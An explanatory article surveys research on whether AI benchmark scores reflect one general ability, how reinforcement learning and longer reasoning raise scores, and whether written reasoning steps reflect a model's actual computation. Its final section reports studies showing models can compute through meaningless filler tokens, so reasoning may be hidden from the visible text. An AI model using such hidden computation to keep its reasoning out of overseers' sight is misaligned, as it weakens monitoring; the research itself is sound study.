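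Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology to examine what standard benchmarks leave out. In Raven's matrices, the model completes a grid of patterns. In a spatial working memory test, it searches boxes for tokens while avoiding unnecessary return visits to the same box. In the Wisconsin card sorting test, it works out a hidden sorting rule and must notice when the rule changes. The models' overall scores on these tests had a correlation of 0.86 with their average scores on eleven standard benchmarks, which suggests that the general factor extends to fairly basic cognitive tasks.

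The picture version of Raven's matrices was an exception, with a correlation of only 0.09. But it correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract patterns, for the six models with scores on both. This would make sense if visual puzzles depend on an ability that the standard set barely measures, but the samples are too small to be sure. With ten models, a measured correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

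### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The best-known attempt to put the summary claim into practice is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They wanted to compare models that had never taken the same tests, because most benchmarks soon become too easy to separate new models, and new benchmarks are too hard for old ones. Their formula is

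score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The predicted score follows an S-shaped curve, like the one in *Observational Scaling Laws*, and is 50% where C equals D.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together so that the formula matched the known scores as closely as possible. Since only differences between C and D matter, the scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set both by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index uses the same method with a different scale and continually updated data.

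On their scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula predicts scores of 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5 on WinoGrande. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, it would predict 23% and 88%. The same gap in capability changes scores much more when a benchmark's difficulty is close to the models' capabilities than when it is far below them.

The numbers have meaning only in relation to other models and benchmarks. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* criticizes this lack of a real-world reference point and adds human results to the scale to provide one.

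The formula assumes that one number is enough, but how well it fits depends on the data. Ho and colleagues measure the fit with R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explain. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. These figures measure only how well the index summarises scores that were used to build it. The same caution applies to the index's correlations with individual benchmarks, which Epoch AI found ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90.

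A fairer test is whether the index predicts something that was not used to build it. Ho and colleagues tried this with time horizons published by the organisation METR. A model's time horizon is an estimate of the longest task, measured in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. The researchers fitted a line to about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The index predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85. The 18 individual benchmarks (out of 38) with enough data for the same test had a median R² of 0.62. This is good evidence for the summary claim, because combining many benchmarks into one number gave better predictions than most benchmarks did alone.

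Some of the index's errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that developers optimise for different abilities, and say that one number cannot fully describe a model. An earlier analysis of nearly the same data found a second component, nicknamed "Claudiness", with the same mix of strong coding and weak vision.

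The choice of benchmarks also affects the index. Ho and colleagues think their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would almost double its weight without adding any new questions.

### Predicting answers from a profile of abilities

The main alternative is to measure a model's abilities separately. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines 18 scales for what a question demands. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover other sources of difficulty, such as how unusual the question is. GPT-4o followed written guidelines to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with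 the consensus of five people.

The researchers then tested 15 models. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, which is similar to what a score means on Epoch's index. To isolate each ability, they used only questions that demanded no more of any other ability than of the one being measured.

They explain the advantage with a small example. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail, because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the question demands 4. Comparing averages would predict success, since the model's average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is only 1.25.

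These profiles can predict directly whether a model will answer correctly, by comparing its abilities with the question's demands, but Zhou and colleagues prefer to train a separate predictor for each model. Each estimates the model's chance of success from the question's demands and how easily someone could guess the answer. On familiar tasks, these predictors distinguished successes from failures about as well as the best alternatives, which used the question's text, and their probabilities were more accurate. On tasks and benchmarks not seen in training, their predictions were substantially better than those of the best alternative.

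That is impressive, because prediction is most useful on new tasks, but it doesn't refute the summary claim. The index predicts a model's average score on a benchmark, whereas Zhou and colleagues predict individual answers. A model's general level can largely determine its average even if particular demands determine which questions it gets wrong. They also report much better predictions than average accuracy alone gives, but that baseline is weak because it assigns every question the same chance of success. A single capability number combined with a difficulty rating for each question would be a fairer comparison. The 18 scales also may not measure 18 independent abilities. Most of the demands overlapped only moderately in the questions tested, but two pairs correlated above 0.8.

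### How much one number leaves out

A general factor can account for most of the variation in scores and still leave large errors in predicting any one score. In Ilić and Gignac's data, models' scores on a typical test had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, which is roughly how far a model tends to be from the average. If the general factor accounts for 66% of the variance, the typical prediction error is 20 points times the square root of the remaining 34%, or about 12 points. Chinchilla's lead over Gopher on MMLU was smaller than that, at 7.6 points. A single number can separate a strong model from a weak one quite reliably, but it will often misrank two similar models on a particular test.

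Model rankings are least stable at the top. Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor, after adjusting for who submitted each model and how they tuned it. This ranking correlated with the leaderboard's at 0.86 overall. Of the models in the leaderboard's bottom 1%, 64% were also in the bottom 1% of the new ranking, but only one model was in the top 1% of both.

Scores therefore reduce to one general factor on standard benchmarks when the models differ widely in overall ability. That factor is much less useful for choosing between the leading models, and the pattern may not hold at all for tasks that standard benchmarks barely cover, such as visual puzzles.

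## What causes the general factor?

A model's scores on standard benchmarks can largely be summarised by one number. A single underlying ability would explain this, but so would several other things. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with thermometers and economic indexes. A factor analysis of readings from several mediocre thermometers in many different places will recover the temperature, which causes the readings. An economic index also summarises many figures that move together, but it causes none of them. The general factor summarises benchmark scores in either case, but it causes them only if it is like temperature.

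### Explanations from human psychology

Spearman thought that one real capacity, a kind of mental energy, lay behind the correlations among people's test scores. Later researchers proposed other candidates, including processing speed, working memory, control of attention and even the functioning of mitochondria (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021, *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*). The main objection is that after a century of research, there is still no agreement on what the capacity is or how it affects test scores. If language models have such a capacity, raising it will improve the models' performance on every task that draws on it, including tasks they were never trained for.

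In 1916 Godfrey Thomson argued that psychologists could explain the correlations between tests without a general capacity. He supposed that the mind has many small processes, which he called bonds, and that every test uses a sample of them. Two tests then correlate because their samples overlap. Suppose there are 1,000 independent processes of equal importance and each test uses 800 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 640, so their scores will correlate at about 640/800, or 0.8.

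Thomson never said what the bonds were, and critics have pointed out that some very narrow tests correlate strongly with the general factor, even though a narrow test should use few processes. Van der Maas and colleagues are unsure how strong that evidence is. For AI, the theory implies that training on one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share processes. A model that learns to keep track of brackets might improve at both coding and algebra but not at reading maps.

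Van der Maas's own theory, mutualism, holds that abilities start out separate and help each other grow. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn to reason, for example, and better reasoning makes it easier to work out what new words mean. He borrowed the mathematics from models of species that benefit one another. For an ability x that receives help from an ability y,

growth of x = a·x·(1 − x/K) + a·c·x·y/K

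The first term is ordinary S-shaped growth towards x's own limit, K, at a speed set by a. The second is the help from y, with c as its strength. Growth stops when x = K + c·y. If y has its own limit, L, and receives equally strong help from x, it stops at y = L + c·x. Solving the two equations together gives

x = (K + c·L) / (1 − c²) and y = (L + c·K) / (1 − c²)

Each ability therefore depends on both limits. If the limits are unrelated across people and vary equally, the correlation between the abilities is 2c/(1 + c²). With c = 0.5 this is 0.8, the same as in the example of Thomson's theory. With many abilities, much weaker help is enough to make all the correlations positive.

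A mutualism model in which every ability helps every other equally predicts exactly the same pattern of correlations as a model with one general factor and equal loadings. Scores from a single point in time can't distinguish the two models, so researchers have followed people over time. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit et al., 2017) studied 785 people aged 14 to 25 and tested 566 of them twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies later gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more vocabulary. Mutualism fitted these gains better than a general factor did. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) found the same in 227 children aged six to eight. It also used simulated data of a similar size to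 check that a rival theory could have fitted better if it had been true.

These studies cover only two abilities and didn't manipulate either, but their design would be quite easy to apply to AI because developers save copies of a model at intervals during pretraining. If mutualism holds for language models, copies that are ahead on one skill should afterwards improve faster on others, and the correlations between skills should grow during training.

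The most recent of the four theories is process overlap theory, by Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway. It keeps Thomson's overlapping samples but specifies some of the processes. Most test questions need a few processes that control attention, such as keeping a goal in mind or ignoring a distraction, and others specific to words or shapes. No single process is necessary for every question. A person has to manage every part of a question to answer it, so strength in one domain can't compensate for weakness in another. If someone has a 90% chance of managing the spatial part of a puzzle and a 50% chance of managing the attention part, their chance of solving it is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. Perfect spatial skill would raise this only to 50%, while raising the attention part to 90% would bring it to 81%.

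In people, attention processes limit performance on many different tests, so the scores correlate. A language model might have a similar bottleneck, such as its ability to follow instructions through a long task. Removing that bottleneck would improve coding, legal work and research together, much as a rise in general ability would. But the gains would stop once something else became the limit, such as the model's knowledge of law.

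### Release date as a common cause

AI models also have a source of correlation that people mostly lack, since newer models tend to be better at nearly everything. Suppose two skills have nothing to do with each other, and a model's level at each is its release date plus some independent noise:

skill A = date + noise A

skill B = date + noise B

If the release date has a variance of 4 across the models and each noise term has a variance of 1, each skill has a variance of 5. The two skills share only the date, so their covariance is 4 and their correlation is 4/5, or 0.8. Among models released at the same time, the date is constant and the correlation is 0.

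With twelve skills like these, the first component would account for 82% of the variance, even though none of the skills would help with any other. That is more than the 75% that Haznitrama and colleagues found in real scores.

Training compute can have the same effect. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) assumes that scores on two mathematics benchmarks each follow an S-shaped curve as pretraining compute increases. Each score must then predict the other, and the relationship becomes a straight line after a logit transformation, which straightens the S-curves. This would be true even if the two benchmarks had no skill in common.

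In the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, a network learns separate skills in a set order, and its score on every test depends on how far down the list it has got. One number would therefore describe each network's scores perfectly, even if no skill helped with any other.

One remedy is to remove the effect of release date or size from each score and check whether what remains still correlates. If it does after adjusting for date, something besides date connects the scores. But the correlation can disappear even if a general ability caused it. If such an ability had risen steadily with release date and raised both skills, the example would have the same scores, and adjusting for date would remove the ability's effect along with the trend.

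### "Claudiness" and the two worlds

Epoch AI looked at what remained in its benchmark data after accounting for the first component. It used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and filled in missing scores from the most similar models. The first component accounted for about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight, so it was essentially an average. The second separated agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, from advanced mathematics and video or image questions. It was named "Claudiness" because four of the five models that scored highest on it were versions of Claude Sonnet and the fifth was Claude Opus 4. The five lowest were all OpenAI models, and GPT-5 scored lowest of all.

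Epoch AI sees this as slight evidence for the "contingent" world, because in a strictly "deep" one, Anthropic's work on agentic coding would also have made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics, and it hadn't. However, the second component was barely larger than random data would produce. A milder version of the deep world, with one ability that matters everywhere and some extra practice at particular tasks, would also produce a second component like this.

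Developers' spending may be better evidence. They buy specialised training tasks for particular industries, which would make little sense if one ability improved everything. But Epoch AI points out that the gains from this training might still carry over to other work.

It proposes testing models on something unusual that they couldn't have trained on, to see whether the results follow general capability. But nobody outside the companies knows what the models have trained on, so nobody can be sure what counts as unusual. New benchmarks also get more attention when the top models do badly on them, which creates a selection effect. The neuropsychological tests that Haznitrama and colleagues adapted come fairly close to this proposal, and overall scores on them did follow general capability, but the models tested differed in size, date and developer as well as in ability.

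### Removing size and release date

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, removed the effect of model size from the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sets of difficult questions. He fitted an S-shaped curve relating each score to the number of parameters and kept only the difference between the score and the curve. The average correlation between sets fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 (62% of the total variance) to 9.34 (49%).

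Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for scale. His figures only partly support this, since three-quarters of the average correlation remained after he accounted for size. He also argues that a dominant factor, which held 72% of the shared variance in an ordinary factor analysis, disappeared in his preferred model, where the two largest factors held 41% and 36%. But that model both accounted for size and transformed the scores to allow for S-shaped growth. With the transformation alone, the two largest factors held 41% and 37%, so the dominant factor had already disappeared before he accounted for size.

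However, parameter count is a poor measure of scale because it leaves out training data. Chinchilla outperformed the larger Gopher because it was trained on more data. Some of the remaining correlation could therefore come from differences in training data. Kearns says that a study like his can't establish causes, and suggests intervening on the circuits inside models instead.

Developers mostly don't publish parameter counts for the newest commercial models, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, adjusted for release date instead. He used the 96 model configurations on a July 2026 leaderboard that had scores on all twelve benchmarks, counting the same model at two effort settings as two configurations. When he extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance. After he removed the effect of release date, it accounted for 59.6%.

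That fall of 14.9 points has a 95% interval from −5.3 to +32.7, so the true change could be zero or very large. Counting each base model only once gave a fall of 24.1 points. It is also doubtful that this first factor is the same as overall ability. When Zhu used it alone to predict scores on benchmarks of professional and agentic work, it explained only 11% of the variation, against 77% for a plain average of the other benchmarks. Parallel analysis still found exactly one factor after the adjustment for date, which is a more useful result for the dispute.

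Zhu also tested whether several numbers per model predict benchmark scores better than one. He held out each of the four professional and agentic benchmarks in turn and predicted it from the remaining eleven. With linear methods, three factors explained 81% of the variation and the average explained 77%, a small but statistically clear difference. With methods based on decision trees, the average did better. The tree methods were less accurate overall, which is a reason to prefer the linear result, but a difference this small that depends on the method is weak evidence of separate abilities. Even if the difference holds up, it is evidence against the strictest version of the summary claim and does not show what causes the main factor.

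### Did reasoning models split the factor?

Krakauer (2026) argues in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the general factor has already begun to break up. He grouped models by release period and computed the first component for each group from four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K and MATH (mathematics problems), and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
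| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with the arrival of reasoning models. Krakauer thinks their longer chains of reasoning separated deep search, as in competition mathematics, from breadth of recall. If so, reasoning would be one component that developers can improve separately.

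The evidence for this is very weak. The last period has only four models, and random numbers for four models on four benchmarks would give a first component that explains something like 60% of the variance. The printed eigenvalues also contain an error. With four standardised benchmarks they must add up to 4, but the second is given as 1.88 and the first as 1.8 times larger, so these two alone add up to about 5.3. The calculation probably mixed two formulas for variance, one dividing by the number of models and the other by one less, which would inflate the eigenvalues by a third. If so, the percentages are unaffected and the second eigenvalue should be about 1.4.

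A single ability could produce the same fall. If we replace the date in the earlier example with one real ability that has a variance of 4 across models, and keep the noise at 1, the correlation between any two benchmarks is 0.8. With four benchmarks, the first component holds 85% of the variance. In a group of more similar models, where the same ability has a variance of only 1, the correlation falls to 0.5 and the first component's share to 62.5%. This may well have happened in Krakauer's last period, when the best models were approaching the maximum score on several of the benchmarks.

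Krakauer also removed the first component and found that the remaining parts of the scores mostly correlated negatively, at −0.24 on average across five benchmarks. He takes this as a sign that the general factor hides specialised groups. But with five benchmarks, the average would be about −0.25 whatever the scores were, because the benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the first component. What remains of a model's five scores must therefore add up to roughly zero, so if one is above zero, the others must be below it on balance. The individual pairs are more interesting, as MATH still correlated positively with GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions (0.59), and GSM8K with HumanEval (0.53).

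Some of his other results favour a lasting general factor. When he added models one at a time instead of splitting them into periods, the first component's share of the variance on the four benchmarks stayed above 90%. Removing a steady time trend from 19 models' scores on the five benchmarks lowered that share from 90% to 77%, but parallel analysis still supported one factor.

### Evidence from inside the models

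Researchers can also disable parts of a model and see what stops working. Han, Andreas and colleagues did this in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), testing six models on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and reasoning about the physical world. For each task they used pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated each neuron's importance from how much its activity differed between the two problems and how strongly that difference affected the answer.

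They then selected the most important 0.1% of neurons for each task. Two tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and two tasks in different domains shared 3.0%. They replaced these neurons' activity on one version of a problem with their activity on the other version. This lowered accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in different domains. The drops were 32.0% and 3.0% for formal reasoning, and 7.9% and 2.0% for social reasoning.

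Reasoning about arithmetic, people and physical objects relied on largely different neurons, which is a problem for the view that the general factor is one faculty of reasoning. Thomson's theory and process overlap fit this result better. But the domains weren't completely separate. Their 3.0% overlap is far more than chance, since two random sets of neurons this small would share about 0.1% or less.

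The method could also have missed a general process. It assigns no importance to a neuron that does the same thing for 86 + 15 as for 86 + 16, even if the model needs that neuron to answer. Understanding the question or keeping track of the instructions might depend on such neurons. Han and colleagues also examined only one type of component, leaving out the attention mechanism, which moves information between parts of the text.

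### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A defender of the deep world can point to the correlations that survive every adjustment. In Kearns's data, for example, models of the same size that did well on one task still tended to do well on others, even though many of the tasks have little in common. We would not expect this if the skills were unrelated.

The best answer from the contingent side is that the general factor may reflect differences between developers. A company with more money, cleaner data and better engineers will do better work on coding, mathematics and translation, even if work on one doesn't improve the others. Parameter counts and release dates don't capture these differences, and more of the same statistics won't settle the question, because nobody has a list of everything that good developers do well.

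An experiment could settle it by keeping the developer, the starting model and the budget the same. Researchers would make two copies of one model. They would train the first on a single skill, such as abstract puzzles, and give the second the same amount of further training on ordinary text. They would then test both on unrelated skills, which neither copy had practised. The explanations predict different results:

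| Source of the general factor | Effect of training on puzzles alone |
|---|---|
| One capacity | Scores rise on all tests, most on those with the highest loadings |
| Overlapping processes | Scores rise on tests that use the same processes as the puzzles |
| Mutual help | Other skills change little at first, but the model learns them faster in later training |
| A shared bottleneck | Scores rise wherever the bottleneck was the limit, then stop rising |
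| Release date or developer quality | Other scores do not change |

Either result would need checking. If nothing else improved, the first copy might have learned only tricks for that kind of puzzle, so the researchers would have to test it on puzzles of a new design to show that it had gained any real ability. If everything improved, the cause might be trivial, such as learning to answer in the format the tests require.

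## What grows when reasoning is scaled?

To run such an experiment on reasoning, researchers would first have to decide what counts as more reasoning. Psychologists and AI developers use the word "reasoning" for different things.

### Two meanings of the word

Psychologists use "reasoning" to mean drawing conclusions that the available information supports. In deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. In induction, a person generalises from particular cases, so the conclusion is only probable. In analogy, a person applies a relation from a familiar case to a new one. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) similarly defines reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from each other.

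The same essay describes Santa Fe Institute research in which reasoning models did very well on analogy-like visual puzzles by using surface-level shortcuts. A psychologist using this definition would not count those answers as analogical reasoning, even though they were correct.

Developers scale the number of tokens a model writes before its answer and the amount of compute they use for reinforcement learning (RL) with checkable problems. Neither quantity depends on whether the model's steps are logically sound, so both can grow while reasoning in the psychologist's sense stays the same.

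The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned about this kind of naming in 1976, according to Quanta Magazine. A researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needs to prove. McDermott advised calling it "G0034" and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

### How developers train a model to reason

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical training loop for mathematics:

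1. The developer takes a batch of 48 problems with known answers.
2. The model writes 16 attempts at each problem. It picks tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. A program strips out the intermediate steps and checks the final answer. A correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns −1.
4. The training algorithm compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem.
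5. It adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in better-than-average attempts become more probable and the tokens in worse ones less probable.
6. The loop starts again with the adjusted model.

In GRPO, a widely used version of this method, the comparison in the fourth step is

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong attempt has an advantage of −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage rises to 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly.

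If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, makes this point in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. It is the main reason developers apply RL to a pretrained model, since an untrained one would almost never produce a correct answer by chance.

The reward also depends only on the final answer, so if a successful attempt contains a mistaken or irrelevant step, the algorithm makes that step more likely along with the rest.

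### Why longer answers score higher

A model can also score higher without more training if it writes more before answering. It does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can do very little work on 47 × 86 if it answers immediately. If it first writes that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, it can read those results and only has to add them. Writing more also gives it a chance to notice a mistake and start again. Another way to use more compute is to sample several answers and take the most common one.

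When OpenAI launched o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published curves showing how scores on AIME problems rose with compute per answer and with RL compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord estimates from these curves that 100 times more compute per answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. He estimates that 100 times more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, or roughly 16 points for each tenfold increase.

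The two kinds of scaling depend on each other. Ord compares Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the base model it probably came from. At the same answer length, the reasoning model was only slightly better. But it could make good use of about 30 times as many tokens, and most of its improvement came from the extra tokens.

More tokens do not always help. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open models with 32 billion parameters on 60 AIME problems. Accuracy peaked at about 12,000 tokens and then fell. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether models can arrange scattered information into a hierarchy, found no gain from raising GPT-5.6 Terra's reasoning effort. The average score changed by −1.0 points, with a 95% interval from −3.0 to +0.7. But the higher setting used only 12% more tokens, which would have added only about 1.5 points on OpenAI's old AIME curve.

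### The ceiling on reinforcement learning

OpenAI's RL curve looks straight on a logarithmic scale, but accuracy can't exceed 100%, so it has to bend eventually. Khatri and colleagues fitted the whole shape with

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after an amount of RL compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

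Their largest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU is the kind of processor used for AI). They fitted the curve to the first half and correctly predicted the second. The fitted ceiling was 0.645 and B was 1.7, which gives:

| RL compute, relative to the halfway point | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 2% |
| Half | 24% |
| The same | 50% |
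| Double | 76% |
| Ten times | 98% |

Nearly all the improvement comes within a hundredfold range of compute, and a further tenfold increase adds almost nothing. Fitting a power law, the form that pretraining laws use, to the same data led to the prediction that the model would eventually solve everything.

The ceiling depends on the model and the training recipe. In one comparison, computing the model's final probabilities with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 also raised it, as did starting from a larger model. So a curve that levels off does not show that reasoning itself has reached a limit.

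Shen, Li and colleagues connected this curve to pretraining in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). They used chess so that they could control all of a model's training data. They pretrained small models on human games, trained them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then applied RL on puzzles. Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL. Until the curve levelled off, each tenfold increase in RL compute raised a model's score by a fixed amount, which was larger for models pretrained on more games. A language model with a billion parameters showed the same pattern on mathematics.

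These results make it hard to treat RL as scaling reasoning separately from knowledge, because the returns to RL depend on what the model learned in pretraining. The curves may also be less regular outside a single domain. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the curves' reliability as forecasts varied with the training mixture and the domain tested.

### Ord's argument about cost

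Ord argues that this kind of progress takes a lot of compute. On OpenAI's charts, scores rise about half as steeply with RL compute as with compute per answer, so RL needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. It would take 10,000 times more RL compute to match the gain from 100 times more compute per answer. A later OpenAI chart fits this estimate: scores across o1 and o3 rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

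Developers could afford such increases because their spending on RL started from almost nothing. If RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, multiplying it by ten raises the total training bill by only about 9%, but once RL costs as much as pretraining, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. Ord thought in November 2025 that leading developers were close to that point. Most further gains would then have to come from longer answers, which the developer pays for every time someone uses the model. He added that longer answers give a model more time without making it more intelligent.

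The number of reasoning tokens needed also rises faster than the difficulty of the task. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates that a task that takes people ten times as long needs about 15 times as many tokens.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL's gains come largely through longer outputs but disputes how long the added cost will last. It estimates that the price of any fixed level of capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. For example, o4-mini used 43 million tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used only 5 million that December. The cost of reaching that score fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

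Epoch AI also objects that the 10,000-fold figure rests on a few points read off charts without absolute numbers, and that better algorithms can change the slope. Khatri and colleagues' recipe, for example, had more than twice the slope of GRPO. These are strong reasons to doubt the exact figure, but there is still a difference between a longer answer and a better model, and it would matter even if tokens were free.

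### Does the training add ability?

RL might teach a model to solve new problems or only make it solve old ones more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell these apart with Pass@N, the share of problems a model solves at least once in N attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

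1 − (1 − p)^N

and Pass@N is the average of this over all the problems.

Suppose a base model solves each problem with probability 0.01. Training raises the probability to 0.9 on half the problems and lowers it to 0 on the other half.

| Attempts (N) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 45% |
| 10 | 10% | 50% |
| 69 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% |
| 1,024 | Nearly 100% | 50% |

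The trained model is 45 times better than the base model when each gets one attempt, but it solves half as many problems when each gets 1,024. The trained model is therefore the better choice for someone who needs an answer right away, unless they can easily check a thousand answers, in which case the base model is better.

Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in real models. They compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters with RL-trained versions of the same models on mathematics, coding and visual problems. The trained models did better when given a few attempts, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the largest base model was ahead by about nine points at 128 attempts. Training increased both the number of problems the models almost always solved and the number they never solved.

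Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 elementary problems that it rarely solved, and for 24 of them found at least one solution with sound reasoning. They concluded that RL mostly draws out solutions the base model could already produce. In contrast, training a small model to imitate a stronger model's solutions did expand the range of problems it could solve. Their more specific claim, that the RL-trained model's reasoning paths all exist in the base model, is less well supported, because they measured the base model's probability of producing those paths for only two problems.

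The training loop helps explain the losses. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a batch of 16 attempts will contain no successes 85% of the time. The model then gets no signal that reinforces the rare solution, and updates from other problems may make it less likely. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that problems a model can solve only through repeated sampling are fragile in this way.

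Other researchers reply that totals hide gains on individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. Some that the model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more went from solvable to unsolved. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports a similar result for ordinary GRPO, which lost 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve and newly solved 5.4%. Cheng and colleagues found that coverage widened on some tasks and narrowed on others.

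However, a model may solve a "newly solved" problem with the same method it used before. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts. If training raises the chance per attempt to 1%, the model will probably succeed at least once in 256 attempts, and the problem will count as newly solved.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that making existing steps more reliable can produce new capabilities, because errors compound over a long solution. If a solution takes 50 steps and every one must be right, raising the reliability of each step from 80% to 98% lifts the success rate from about one in 70,000 to 36%. The model can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach, without having learned any new kind of step.

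In the chess experiment, Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles RL mostly reinforced correct moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought out correct moves the model had almost never made, but it also reinforced wrong ones. The rate at which the larger models solved a puzzle within 16 attempts barely changed. RL clearly makes success more frequent, but whether that counts as added ability depends partly on how many attempts the model is allowed.

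### Are the written steps the reasoning?

*Beyond Semantics* (Kambhampati, 2025) tested how much the meaning of a reasoning model's intermediate text matters. It trained models from scratch on a formal problem, using step-by-step solver traces in which a program could check every step. These models did much better than models trained on solutions alone, but they sometimes reached a correct solution through an invalid trace. Other models, trained on traces unrelated to the problems they accompanied, did about as well as those trained on correct traces, and better on problems unlike the training set.

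Other experiments replace a model's written steps with meaningless filler. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) introduced such a test, using rows of dots. If the dots help, the model must be using the extra tokens for computation that the text doesn't show. Models of that period gained nothing from them. However, *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) found that small models trained to use dots could do as well with them as with ordinary written reasoning on certain artificial tasks.

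Some recent models benefit from filler tokens without being specially trained to use them. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* tested Claude Opus 4.5 on competition mathematics problems that it had to answer without writing any steps. Putting a meaningless sequence of numbers before the answer raised its score from 45% to 51%. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) cites a larger gain for Gemini 3 Pro, from 18% to 34%, on questions that require connecting three facts.

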